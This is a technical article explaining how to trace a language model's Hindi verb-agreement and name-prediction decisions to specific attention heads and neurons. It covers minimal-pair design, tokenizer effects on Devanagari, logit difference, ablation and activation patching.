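# Tracing Language Model Decisions to Neurons and Attention Heads in Hindi

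## What it means to trace a decision, and what Hindi changes

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's weights and activations produce its output. In a language model, researchers try to identify the parts of the network that produce a particular word. A researcher who asks why a model continues an English sentence with "are" rather than "is" might find a few components that carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the verb's position.

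Most such lists come from English. According to *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of translation in Google's Gemma models, few researchers test whether a finding keeps its meaning or its causal role in another language. Hindi is a large gap in this research. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) ranks it third by number of speakers, with about 528 million in India, yet Hindi makes up less than 0.2 percent of Common Crawl, a web archive widely used as training text. Hindi verbs also follow grammatical rules that English verbs never do, and people write the language in two scripts.

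### From tokens to a score

In the invented sentence लड़के ने रोटी जल्दी से खाई (*laṛke ne roṭī jaldī se khāī*), "The boy ate the bread quickly," the verb खाई is feminine because in this construction it agrees with its object, the feminine noun रोटी, "bread". With the masculine noun आम, "mango", the verb would be खाया. If the sentence is cut off after खा, a language model has to supply either ई or या. This is the decision to trace, where "decision" means only that one continuation gets a higher score than the other.

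A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Suppose that it cuts the verb after खा (not every tokenizer would). The model looks up a vector for each token, typically a list of some thousands of numbers. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every later part of the model adds something. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for position *i* in layer *l* as

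$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where *a* is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and *f* is the output of its feed-forward network, or MLP.

Only attention heads move information from one position to another. At खा, a head computes a query vector, and at खा and every earlier position it computes a key vector and a value vector. It scores each position by how well the key matches the query, then scales the scores and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The head adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at खा. A head that gives most of its weight to रोटी can therefore carry the noun's feminine gender to खा, where the model predicts the verb ending.

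The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so at खा its only information about रोटी is what the heads have already brought there. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually producing a much larger vector, applies a nonlinear function to each element, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each element of the large middle vector is a neuron. An active neuron adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by its activation, and a neuron that is active after a feminine object could raise the score of ई this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in general, heads route and combine information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

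After the last layer, *L*, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. The result is one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since every component only adds to the stream, the final score comes apart into a sum again. Write *u*<sub>f</sub> for the unembedding vector of the feminine ending ई and *u*<sub>m</sub> for that of the masculine या. The logit difference between them is

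$$(u_f - u_m)\cdot h^L = (u_f - u_m)\cdot\Big(h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(a^l + f^l\big)\Big)$$

so each head and each neuron has its own share in the preference for the feminine form. The equation leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalization, which for any one input is close to a constant factor. It also counts only direct contributions. A head in layer 5 may add nothing to the score of ई and still matter a great deal, because a neuron in layer 20 reads what that head wrote.

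### Circuits, correlation and cause

Because of such indirect effects, researchers look for circuits as well as ranking single components. Rai and colleagues define a circuit as the part of a model's computational graph that implements a given behaviour. The graph's nodes are components, or the features they represent, and its edges are the connections between them. Their example has two attention heads and a text in which "Dursley" has occurred as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The first head records at "urs" that the previous token was "D". When "D" appears again, the second head, an induction head, uses that record to raise the score of "urs".

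Agreement also has a published circuit. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied English and Spanish in Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They found an attention head that writes the subject's number into the residual stream as a direction. Later neurons read that direction and promote the singular or plural verb. By intervening on the direction, they could flip the verb's predicted number across the two languages. The route from रोटी to खाई sketched above has the same structure, but it is a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

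Candidates for such a route are easy to find, but many are false. A neuron that fires when the object is रोटी, लड़की ("girl") or गाड़ी ("car") and stays inactive on आम may be detecting feminine nouns, or it may be responding to the vowel sign ी at the end of all three words. Testing it on आदमी ("man"), which is masculine but ends in ी, and भाषा ("language"), which is feminine but ends in ा, helps separate the two explanations. Even if the neuron stays inactive on आदमी and fires on भाषा, it may not affect the verb. Its output could instead contribute to predicting adjectives, many of which also agree in gender in Hindi, while other neurons that receive input from the same head set the verb ending. The neuron's activation would then track the verb ending perfectly without influencing it.

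Probing has the same weakness. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as gender, from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information. Rai and colleagues class this as evidence of correlation only; the model may not use the information.

Showing that a component causes a decision requires an intervention. In the Hindi example, the researcher would run the sentence with आम, store the output of one head, insert it into the run with रोटी, and see whether the preference moves from ई towards या. This is called activation patching. Another intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution entirely. Before calling something a neuron for "blue", Barez and colleagues want evidence that it is strongly active on the word and near zero elsewhere, and that changing its activation shifts the model's output towards or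 away from blue things. Few neurons are this selective. Many respond to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity, so intervening on a neuron to change the Hindi verb ending may disturb something else as well.

Barez and colleagues point out that even a successful intervention may reveal one causal path and miss others that have the same effect. They add that most circuit methods explain a single predicted token and are hard to apply to behaviour that unfolds over a long answer. This second limitation is less of a problem for verb endings, because they are short.

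### Hindi script and grammar

Hindi's standard script is Devanagari. A consonant letter stands for the consonant followed by a short *a*, and a vowel sign on the letter replaces that *a* with another vowel, so क is *ka*, का is *kā*, की is *kī* and को is *ko*. Much of Hindi inflection changes only one such sign. लड़का is "boy", लड़की is "girl", and लड़के is "boys", or "boy" before a postposition. Computers store the vowel sign as a separate character after the consonant, so a tokenizer may keep it with the word or split it off. Tokenizers that fall back on bytes can even split the sign itself, since each Devanagari character takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding. The position of a word's gender marking in the token sequence therefore depends partly on the tokenizer.

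Many people also type Hindi in Latin letters, especially in messages and on social media. They follow no single spelling, so लड़की appears as both *ladki* and *larki*. Some romanized words look like English ones: थे ("were") becomes *the*, and मैं ("I") becomes *main*. A component that responds to English may therefore respond to a romanized sentence containing these words for reasons unrelated to its grammar. Some developers deliberately train on romanized text. Vaidya and colleagues note that Google Research India trained its model MuRIL on 17 Indian languages and transliterated versions of them.

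Hindi's basic word order is subject, object, verb. A model processing text from left to right has therefore processed both nouns before it reaches the verb, whereas in the English sentence "The boy ate the bread" it has to produce the verb before the object appears. Hindi also marks case with postpositions, which follow the noun and determine which noun the verb agrees with.

| Sentence | Meaning | What the verb agrees with |
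|---|---|---|
| लड़का रोटी खाता है | The boy eats bread | the subject लड़का: masculine singular |
| लड़के ने रोटी खाई | The boy ate bread | the object रोटी: feminine singular |
| लड़के ने लड़की को देखा | The boy saw the girl | neither noun: masculine singular by default |

The postposition ने marks the subject of a transitive verb in the perfective, the form for completed action, and the verb does not agree with a noun marked by ने. को marks recipients and also definite objects, especially people, and it blocks agreement in the same way. To get all three rows right, a model needs more than the gender of the nearest noun. Pronouns provide less information about gender, because वह means both "he" and "she" and only the verb shows which.

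English verb agreement is much simpler. English verbs never inflect for gender or agree with an object, and apart from "be" they mark agreement only in the third person singular of the present tense ("she eats"). An English agreement circuit could supply part of what Hindi needs, such as a head that carries a noun's number to the verb position, but not the rule that switches agreement from one noun to the other when ने appears.

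### Urdu and Marathi as controls

A component that responds to Hindi text but not to English may be responding to the language or only to its script. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses work that controls for script, suggesting that an apparent association with a language may be an association with its writing system.

Comparing Hindi with Urdu and Marathi helps separate the effect of script from that of language. Hindi and Urdu are standard forms of one spoken language, Hindustani, and differ only slightly in grammar, but Urdu uses a form of the Perso-Arabic script. Marathi is a separate language, with three genders where Hindi has two, but it shares the Devanagari script with Hindi. A neuron that is active on Hindi and Marathi but not Urdu most likely responds to the script. One that is active on Urdu and on Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin letters,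 but not on Marathi, is a much better candidate for a neuron that represents the language itself.

Differences in vocabulary and in the amount of available text complicate the comparison. Formal Urdu borrows heavily from Persian and Arabic, and formal Hindi from Sanskrit, so their vocabularies differ in the edited text that makes up much of the training data. Hindi accounts for 0.197 percent of Common Crawl, Urdu for 0.030 percent and Marathi for 0.024 percent, according to Vaidya and colleagues. Training data in those proportions contains about seven times as much Hindi as Urdu and eight times as much Hindi as Marathi, so a model's weak response to Marathi could simply reflect a lack of training data. On Wikipedia, however, Urdu has more articles than Hindi.

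### Three things called a "Hindi model"

Vaidya and colleagues counted 28 language models with some ability in Indian languages. Ten were built specifically for those languages, and all ten covered Hindi. Dividing the models this way is enough for a survey of abilities, but comparing their components requires knowing where each model's weights came from, and there are three cases.

Meta trained the multilingual model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. It supports English and seven other languages, of which Hindi is the only Indian one. The model processes English and Hindi with the same weights, so a researcher can observe the same attention head in both languages.

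Developers make a Hindi-adapted model by taking a model trained mainly on English and training it further on Hindi. Each head has a predecessor at the same layer and number in the original model, so comparing the two makes sense. But a model's history can be hard to establish. Vaidya and colleagues describe OpenHathi, from the Indian company Sarvam, as pre-trained from scratch in one place and as fine-tuned on Llama in another. Its Llama licence fits only the fine-tuning account.

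Other developers put a large amount of Hindi into training from the start. Sarvam, for example, trained Sarvam-1 on ten Indian languages, using a corpus of two trillion tokens built with the help of synthetic data. Head 18 of layer 20 in such a model is unrelated to head 18 of layer 20 in Llama, so researchers can compare only what the heads do. For this reason, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) never matched head positions across the six models, from five families, that they studied in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They compared languages within each model and then compared the similarity scores across models.

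### Do the methods work, and do the circuits reappear?

Hindi raises two separate questions: whether the tracing methods work on Hindi text at all, and whether the circuits that researchers found in English also appear in Hindi.

The arithmetic of patching is the same in every language. The difficulty is in meeting two conditions: the tokens of the two sentences have to line up, and the model has to get the answer right before any patching. Gidi and colleagues started with 34 languages, filtered their prompts on both conditions, and kept a language in a given model only if at least 50 prompts remained. Hindi and Urdu each passed in at least one model, which is direct evidence that head-level patching can be run on Hindi. The evidence is limited because the prompts were rigid templates that name a verb and a pronoun and ask for the conjugated form, and the contrasts covered person and number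 but not gender.

Evidence from other languages suggests that circuits reappear to varying degrees. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found highly consistent circuits in English and Spanish, but declined to extend the result to less similar languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, found more transfer of syntactic mechanisms between languages of similar type. In the third person singular, where English itself marks agreement, Gidi and colleagues found that English came closer to languages with full verb agreement. It therefore seems better to ask about Hindi one construction at a time. A circuit for the number of the subject has a fair chance of reappearing, while agreement with the gender of an object has no English counterpart.

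Gidi and colleagues argue that if two languages share circuitry, findings and interventions from one may carry over to the other, and that otherwise work done in English may fail elsewhere and need to be repeated. Failures to find a shared circuit need particularly careful interpretation in Hindi, where a patch may have no effect because the tokenizer split a verb in the wrong place.

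## Building Hindi test sentences that isolate one decision

Building Hindi sentences for patching experiments takes five steps: choosing one decision, writing minimal pairs for it, checking that the model gets them right, checking how the tokenizer splits them, and choosing the number that will measure the model's preference. A minimal pair here is two prompts that differ in one respect and call for different next tokens. Grammar benchmarks use the term for a correct and an incorrect sentence with the same beginning, which is enough for scoring a model, but patching needs two different beginnings, one for each run.

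### Choosing the decision

The words before the decision should fully determine the correct answer. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Kryvosheieva and Levy, 2024) uses Hindi test sentences that meet this condition. In one of them, the model reads साँड़ इनकी गाजर ("the bull their carrot") and scores two verbs. The habitual खाता है ("eats") is correct, because the perfective खाया है ("has eaten") would need ने after साँड़.

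Gender agreement meets the same condition. लड़का जाता है means "the boy goes" and लड़की जाती है means "the girl goes". The noun's gender determines the last vowel of the main verb, ा for masculine and ी for feminine, while the auxiliary है stays the same. The researcher gives the model the sentence up to जात and compares its scores for the two vowels.

The subject has to be a noun, since वह means both "he" and "she". *Anusaaraka*, a description of a translation system for Indian languages, marks the gender by printing {m.} or {f.} after the pronoun, but a test prompt should read like ordinary Hindi. The noun also should not call for an honorific verb. Hindi, like Urdu, uses plural verbs to show respect for a person, and *UrBLiMP* (2025), a set of Urdu minimal pairs, tests this separately. A respected man takes जाते हैं, so titles, words for parents and names of gods are poor subjects for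 a test that expects जाता है.

### The ending-copying confound

The pair लड़का जाता है and लड़की जाती है cannot distinguish gender agreement from copying, because the noun and the verb end in the same vowel sign, ा in the first sentence and ी in the second. An attention head that copied the noun's last sign to the verb would get both sentences right without carrying any information about gender. Patching would not reveal the difference, because moving the head's output from one run to the other would change the verb whether the head carried gender or only copied the sign.

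Such shortcuts are plausible. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) examines errors in English subject-verb agreement and suggests that models may rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics rather than a general rule.

Nouns whose endings do not match their gender help show whether a model relies on the gender or the ending. आदमी ("man") is masculine but ends in ी, which is more typical of feminine nouns, while महिला ("woman") is feminine but ends in ा, which is more typical of masculine nouns. औरत, another feminine word for "woman", has no vowel sign at the end.

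| Subject | Gender | Correct verb | Verb if the model copies the noun's ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| लड़का | masculine | जाता | जाता |
| लड़की | feminine | जाती | जाती |
| आदमी | masculine | जाता | जाती |
| औरत | feminine | जाती | no prediction |
| महिला | feminine | जाती | जाता |

A model that gets the verb right for आदमी and औरत cannot be relying on copying alone, but it may still contain a copying head that a stronger gender signal outweighs. Running the same patch on लड़का/लड़की and on आदमी/महिला would reveal such a head. A gender head should push the verb the same way in both pairs, while a copying head should push it the wrong way in the second.

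The prompt also has to leave out adjectives and possessives. *Don't Overlook the Grammatical Gender* (2023), which tests Hindi-to-English translation, has a template with the word दोस्त ("friend"), which has the same form for men and women. The possessive before it, मेरा or मेरी ("my"), shows the friend's gender and determines whether the verb form later in the sentence is करता or करती. In a prompt with मेरी, a head could get the feminine verb from the possessive without using the noun, and the ending would still match.

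### Object agreement as a control

All the nouns in the table refer to people, so a head might be tracking the sex of a person rather than grammatical gender. Sentences with ने avoid this, because there the verb can agree with a thing:

- राम ने रोटी खाई, "Ram ate bread" (रोटी is feminine)
- राम ने आम खाया, "Ram ate a mango" (आम is masculine)

As a control, we can replace राम with the woman's name सीता, which gives सीता ने रोटी खाई and सीता ने आम खाया, with the same verbs as before. The swap should therefore shift the scores only slightly, as any change of wording does. If they shift about as much as when रोटी replaces आम, the model is using the gender of the wrong noun.

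Kryvosheieva and Levy used such a control in Basque, whose verbs agree with both subject and object. If the two nouns have the same number, a model can get the object's agreement right by using the subject's number, so they made the noun under test differ in number from the others. Similarly, राम ने आम खाया is a weak test because both nouns are masculine. राम ने रोटी खाई and सीता ने आम खाया are better tests because their nouns differ in gender.

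An attention head that always used the gender of the noun nearest the verb would still pass every test with ने, because the object stands directly before the verb. Testing the same nouns in the habitual without ने reveals this shortcut, since the verb then agrees with the subject.

| Construction | Replace आदमी with औरत as subject | Replace आम with रोटी as object |
|---|---|---|
| With ने: आदमी ने आम खाया | no change | खाया becomes खाई |
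| Without ने: आदमी आम खाता है | खाता becomes खाती | no change |

The table uses आदमी and औरत because neither word changes form before ने, whereas लड़का becomes लड़के. Using these words also avoids the honorific reading that राम allows in the second row.

Adding को after the object tests whether a model uses the default masculine verb, as when राम ने बिल्ली देखी ("Ram saw a cat") becomes राम ने बिल्ली को देखा ("Ram saw the cat"). *UrBLiMP* tests the same default in Urdu by pairing the masculine verb with a wrong feminine one that matches the object. Because को makes one prompt a word longer than the other, the Hindi pair is better for checking a model's grammar than for patching.

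### Checking that the model gets them right

If a model does not reliably choose the right verb, there is no successful computation to trace. The test sentences also need checking, because templates can produce bad Hindi. Kryvosheieva and Levy generated 1,000 pairs for each sentence type from a vocabulary of about 300 words, and ten native speakers judged a sample of 30 Hindi pairs. A sentence type passed if most speakers chose the intended sentence in at least four of its five sampled pairs. All six Hindi types passed.

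They then scored five families of multilingual models, including BLOOM and multilingual BERT. Average accuracy on Hindi was 87.3 percent, where guessing would give 50. The exception was multilingual BERT, which favoured the habitual verb even after ने, where it is wrong, and so scored significantly below chance on those sentences. Testing it only on sentences without ने would have wrongly suggested that it followed the rule.

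For patching, a pair should count as correct only if the model gets both prompts right. A model that guessed at random on each prompt would get both right in about a quarter of pairs, so 50 correct pairs out of 200 candidates is no evidence that the model has learned the rule. Researchers should therefore report the share of pairs that pass. They should also report results for masculine and feminine sentences separately. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) found that, in English, GPT-2 Medium preferred the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones in every structure tested. A similar imbalance in Hindi could favour the masculine, which is the default form.

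Sentences with ने need the most care. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) reports that models had the most trouble with the ergative, the Georgian case closest to ने, and suggests that this is partly because the ergative is rare in training text. The Hindi accuracies are more encouraging, but they measure the choice between habitual and perfective. A model could learn that ने requires a perfective verb and still give the verb the wrong gender.

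### How the tokenizer cuts the verb

Most tokenizers first split text into pieces using a fixed pattern. Byte-pair encoding then joins frequent neighbours into tokens within each piece, never across pieces. Many patterns define a word as a run of letters, but Unicode classifies Devanagari vowel signs as marks, not letters, so these patterns break a Hindi word at every vowel sign.

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, measured the effect by training two tokenizers that differed only in whether they treated marks as part of a word. The letters-only version needed 3.36 tokens per Hindi word, and the other needed 1.32. They also classified 1,345 of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found the letters-only pattern in 63.3 percent.

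Llama-3 and Qwen3 are among them. According to Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, a study of Nepali, which also uses Devanagari, their pattern makes each vowel sign the first character of the next piece. Applied to four Hindi verbs, the pattern gives these pieces:

| Verb | Masculine | Feminine | Where the forms part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "goes" | ज + ात + ा | ज + ात + ी | last piece |
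| "saw" | द + ेख + ा | द + ेख + ी | last piece |
| "ate" | ख + ाय + ा | ख + ाई | second piece |
| "gave" | द + िय + ा | द + ी | second piece |

This is convenient for जाता and जाती, which are identical up to a lone final vowel sign, but not for खाया and खाई, which differ from the second piece onward. With that pair, the prompt can stop directly after खा only if byte-pair encoding leaves the vowel sign in ाय and ाई as a separate token. A better object-agreement pair for these models is राम ने घर देखा ("Ram saw the house") and राम ने छत देखी ("Ram saw the roof"). The verbs differ only in the final vowel sign. The nouns घर and छत each consist of two plain consonants, so each takes one piece and has no vowel ending that the model could copy onto the verb.

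The two nouns must also have the same number of tokens, or a patch at the noun will insert an activation at the wrong position. आदमी has two tokens and औरत has one. माली ("gardener", masculine, ending in ी) and महिला have three each, so they align, and they still have endings that suggest the wrong gender. In the control swap, राम has two tokens and सीता has three, so रमा, a woman's name with two tokens, is a better match for राम.

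These counts hold only for the letters-only pattern. Qwen3.5 and Llama-4 use patterns that keep marks with their letters, so जाता may be a single token there. In that case the prompt has to end after the noun, and the choice is between two whole verbs. The tokenizer described in *HindiLLM* (2024) was trained mostly on Hindi text but still separates the final vowel sign of आपका ("your"), so training on Hindi does not guarantee whole words. It is safest to tokenize both versions of the complete sentence with the model's own tokenizer and cut the list of tokens just before the first difference, since typing half a word as a prompt can produce different tokens. Leaving out the danda (।), the Hindi full stop, also helps because the letters-only pattern puts it in the same piece as a final vowel sign.

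#### When the forms part inside a character

A single character can take several tokens, because the tokenizer falls back on the character's bytes when its vocabulary has no token for it. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) places Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in this "byte-fallback regime" for most scripts of the Indian family, with three or more tokens per character. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3 splits Devanagari into byte-level pieces, whereas Llama-2 keeps its characters whole.

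Chaudhary's counts suggest that tokenizers differ in how they split Devanagari. Llama-3 averages 1.18 tokens per piece on Nepali text, so most pieces must be single tokens, and not every character can take three. Qwen3's figures work out to about two tokens per piece, so it is much more likely to split inside a character.

The two vowel signs have these bytes in UTF-8:

- ा is E0 A4 BE
- ी is E0 A5 80

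If each byte is its own token, जाता and जाती first differ at the second byte of the final vowel sign. The last token they share, here E0, is the right place to measure because the model's output there predicts the first difference. If the vocabulary joins E0 A4 and E0 A5 into single tokens, the last shared token is one position earlier.

Unfortunately, A4 against A5 is not the same contrast as masculine against feminine. The sign े is E0 A5 87, so A5 also begins the ending of जाते, the masculine plural. A head that raised the score of A5 might be carrying number, or respect for the subject, and have nothing to do with gender. A4, for its part, begins every ordinary Devanagari consonant. A researcher can check whole endings by adding up log-probabilities:

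$$\log P(\text{ी}) = \log P(\text{E0}) + \log P(\text{A5}\mid\text{E0}) + \log P(\text{80}\mid\text{E0 A5})$$

and likewise for ा. Kryvosheieva and Levy score their continuations by log-probability too, so the method works however the tokenizer cuts the verb.

#### What a last-token filter removes

The simplest solution is to keep just the pairs that differ only in their last token, as Gidi and colleagues did in their 29-language study of agreement. Their filter keeps Spanish *meto* and *metes* ("I put", "you put"), which split into *met* + *o* and *met* + *es*, and discards *conozco* and *conoces* ("I know", "you know"), which differ before the last token.

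With the letters-only pattern, such a filter would discard the perfective forms of many of the most common Hindi verbs: गया/गई ("went"), आया/आई ("came"), किया/की ("did"), दिया/दी ("gave"), लिया/ली ("took") and खाया/खाई ("ate"). The regular verbs that remain, such as देखा/देखी, swap one final sign for another, and a circuit found on them might not handle the irregular forms. Because the filter depends on the tokenizer, two models may also be tested on different verbs, and a difference between their circuits could then come from the choice of verbs.

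### Logit difference

The last step is to fix the metric. For a prompt *x*, let *z* be the model's scores at the position where the two versions part. The logit difference is the score of the right next token minus that of the wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD}(x) = z_{\text{right}}(x) - z_{\text{wrong}}(x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{right}}(x)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)}$$

The second equality holds because the softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same total, which cancels. A value of 0 means the tokens are equally likely, and 2 means the right token is about 7.4 times as likely as the wrong one.

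For patching it helps to keep the two tokens in a fixed order. Let *D*(*x*) be the score of ी minus the score of ा. It should be positive for महिला and negative for माली. The gap between the two prompts,

$$S = D(x_{\text{fem}}) - D(x_{\text{masc}})$$

is the sum of their two logit differences, and any constant leaning towards one gender cancels out of it. Suppose that a model gives *D* = 0.5 after महिला and −3.5 after माली. Then *S* is 4, which shows a clear response to gender, and the average of −1.5 shows that the model also leans towards the masculine. A pair with *S* close to zero is useless for patching, because there is hardly any difference for a patch to transfer.

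Finlayson and colleagues instead used a ratio of probabilities. They swapped the subject's number and computed a "total effect", which equals *e*<sup>*S*</sup> − 1 for a single pair. This is about 1,100 when *S* = 7 and about 22,000 when *S* = 10. A few pairs on which the model is very confident can therefore dominate the average, whereas averaging logit differences gives them much less weight.

The logit difference can also be large when both tokens are improbable. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested whether GPT-2 small, a small English model, could name the person receiving a gift. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and the right name beat the wrong one in 99.3 percent of cases, but the right name's average probability was 49 percent. Checking the probabilities matters most in Hindi when the prompt ends before a whole verb, since the model may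 assign more probability to a verb other than जाता or जाती.

When each side of the decision has several acceptable tokens, a researcher can compare the two sets. Gurgurov and colleagues did this for scripts. They summed the exponentiated scores of all tokens that begin with a native-script character, did the same for tokens that begin with a Latin character, and took the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. The same formula would work for lists of feminine and masculine verb forms, though someone has to compile them. The difference between two single logits divides exactly into a share for each head and neuron, but the set comparison and the summed log-probability of a longer ending do not. Single-token pairs are therefore useful for tracing, even if the grammar check uses more varied verbs.

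### The indirect-object prompt in Hindi

Wang and colleagues wrote the best-known test sentences in circuit research. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. They used 15 templates and chose names, places and objects that were single tokens.

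A direct Hindi translation does not work. With two Indian names, the full sentence is:

जब पवन और अमन बाज़ार गए, तो अमन ने पवन को किताब दी

In the Hindi version of "When Pavan and Aman went to the market, Aman gave Pavan a book," the recipient, पवन को, comes before both the object and the verb. *Automatic Language Identification System for Hindi and Magahi* (2018) gives the same order in its example, literally "Ram-ने Sita-को mango gave". A prompt that runs to the end of the verb therefore already contains the answer.

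If the prompt stops at अमन ने, a name is only one of many possible continuations. In English, "to" signals that a recipient comes next, but Hindi को comes after the name. ने marks अमन as the subject of a perfective verb without identifying the verb. According to *Hindi-Urdu Adposition and Case Supersenses v1.0* (2021), ने appears with verbs of giving, making, saying, seeing and taking. The next word could be किताब ("book"), उसे ("to him") or कहा ("said"). A low score for पवन would then show only that the model predicted a different sentence.

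One repair is to ask a question whose answer is the name:

अमन और पवन बाज़ार गए। वहाँ अमन ने अपने साथी को किताब दी। किताब किसे मिली? जवाब:

One test prompt reads, in translation, "Aman and Pavan went to the market. There Aman gave his companion a book. Who got the book? Answer:" The right continuation is पवन (Pavan) and the wrong one is अमन (Aman). Both are men's names, so gender doesn't distinguish them, and the verb मिली ("got") agrees with the book. Neither name contains a vowel sign, so each has a good chance of being a single token, but the researcher still has to check.

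The order of the names needs to be balanced. If the right answer always came second in the first sentence, a model that repeated the second name would get a perfect score. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) avoids this in English by sampling 100 examples per template in each order, across 15 templates, for a total of 3,000. Half of the Hindi prompts should likewise begin पवन और अमन.

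This repair changes the task. The model must work out that the companion is the other person and answer a question, so some of the heads that matter may be ones it uses for question answering. It might also answer "his companion", which is correct but useless for the test, so the probabilities of the two names need checking along with their logit difference. The heads found this way are not directly comparable with those that Wang and colleagues found in English. A fair comparison would require running the English sentences through the same model in the same question form.

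## Locating the heads and neurons behind a Hindi prediction

Once the minimal pairs and the score are ready, a researcher can look for the heads and neurons that make the score differ between the two prompts in a pair. Take महिला जाती ("the woman goes") and माली जाता ("the gardener goes") in a model whose tokenizer separates the final vowel sign. Both prompts stop after जात, and *D* is again the score of ी minus the score of ा. Suppose *D* is +3.0 for the महिला prompt and −2.0 for the माली prompt. The difference to explain is then 5.0.

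### Direct contributions to the score

Direct logit attribution uses the division of the logit difference into one share per component. If a component's output at the last position is *o*, its share in *D* is

$$(u_f - u_m)\cdot o$$

where *u*<sub>f</sub> and *u*<sub>m</sub> are now the unembedding vectors of ी and ा. The calculation takes one run per prompt.

The shares are best compared across the two prompts. A head with a share of +0.9 after महिला and −0.6 after माली accounts for 1.5 of the gap, while a head with a share of −0.8 after both nouns favours the masculine whatever the subject is and contributes nothing to the gap.

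The shares leave out indirect effects, so a head that works at the noun's position has no share, however much the verb depends on that head.

### Ablation

Ablation shows whether the model depends on a component, including one that acts indirectly. Zero ablation, the simplest version, sets the component's output to zero. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, did this to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-7B, an early Meta model, on 1,600 arithmetic prompts, or about 1.6 million prompt evaluations in total. For 976 of the heads, accuracy fell by 2 percent or less. Removing head L17H22 cut accuracy from 74.8 to 53.4 percent. Most of the loss was in addition, which fell from 96.8 to 42.9 percent, while division lost only about three points.

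Zero ablation can set a component to a value that it never produces in normal use. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2 small and suggested that later components may rely on the average activation as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only the information that varies among those prompts. For the gender pair, the reference set therefore needs equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns. An average over feminine nouns alone would preserve the gender signal that the ablation should remove. Wang and colleagues also averaged within each sentence template, because the same position can hold a different part of speech in another template. Hindi prompts need the same precaution because adding ने shifts every later token.

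Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from the other prompt of the pair. In the महिला run, the researcher replaces a head's output with its output from the माली run. This removes only what differs between the two nouns and preserves other information, such as the fact that a verb ending comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer counterfactual ablation to zero and mean ablation because it is more precise in this way and the inserted values tend to be closer to what the model normally produces.

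### Activation patching and the recovery score

Counterfactual ablation is one direction of activation patching. The other direction starts from the prompt with the "wrong" noun and tests what brings the original answer back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs, which for the gender pair are:

1. Run the महिला prompt (the clean run) and store the activations.
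2. Run the माली prompt (the corrupted run) and record *D*.
3. Run the माली prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its stored value from the महिला run, and record *D* again.

"Corrupted" is only a label here, as both prompts are correct Hindi. The result is usually a fraction of the gap:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

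Suppose patching one head raises *D* from −2.0 to +0.5. Recovery is then (0.5 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch left *D* unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score.

The recoveries of different components need not add up to 1. If a head passes gender to a neuron and the neuron raises the score of ी, patching either one may recover 0.5, but both patches transfer the same signal.

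Patching components individually takes one run per component for each pair. For 50 pairs, Llama-7B's 1,024 heads would take 51,200 runs, and its 352,256 neurons would take about 17.6 million. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise starting with large units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position. If the gender prompt has five tokens, a 32-layer model needs only 160 of these patches per pair. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used this sweep in English, on GPT-2 small, for the task of naming the person who receives a gift. Patching the recipient's name had a positive effect throughout the network, and the last position became important around layers 10 and 11. In the Hindi pair, a similar shift from the end of the noun to जात would show roughly which layers contain the heads that carry the gender between those positions, and the researcher could then patch individual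 heads in those layers.

A successful patch on one pair does not show whether the head carries the noun's gender, its ending or another property of the noun, so the researcher has to repeat the patch with other nouns.

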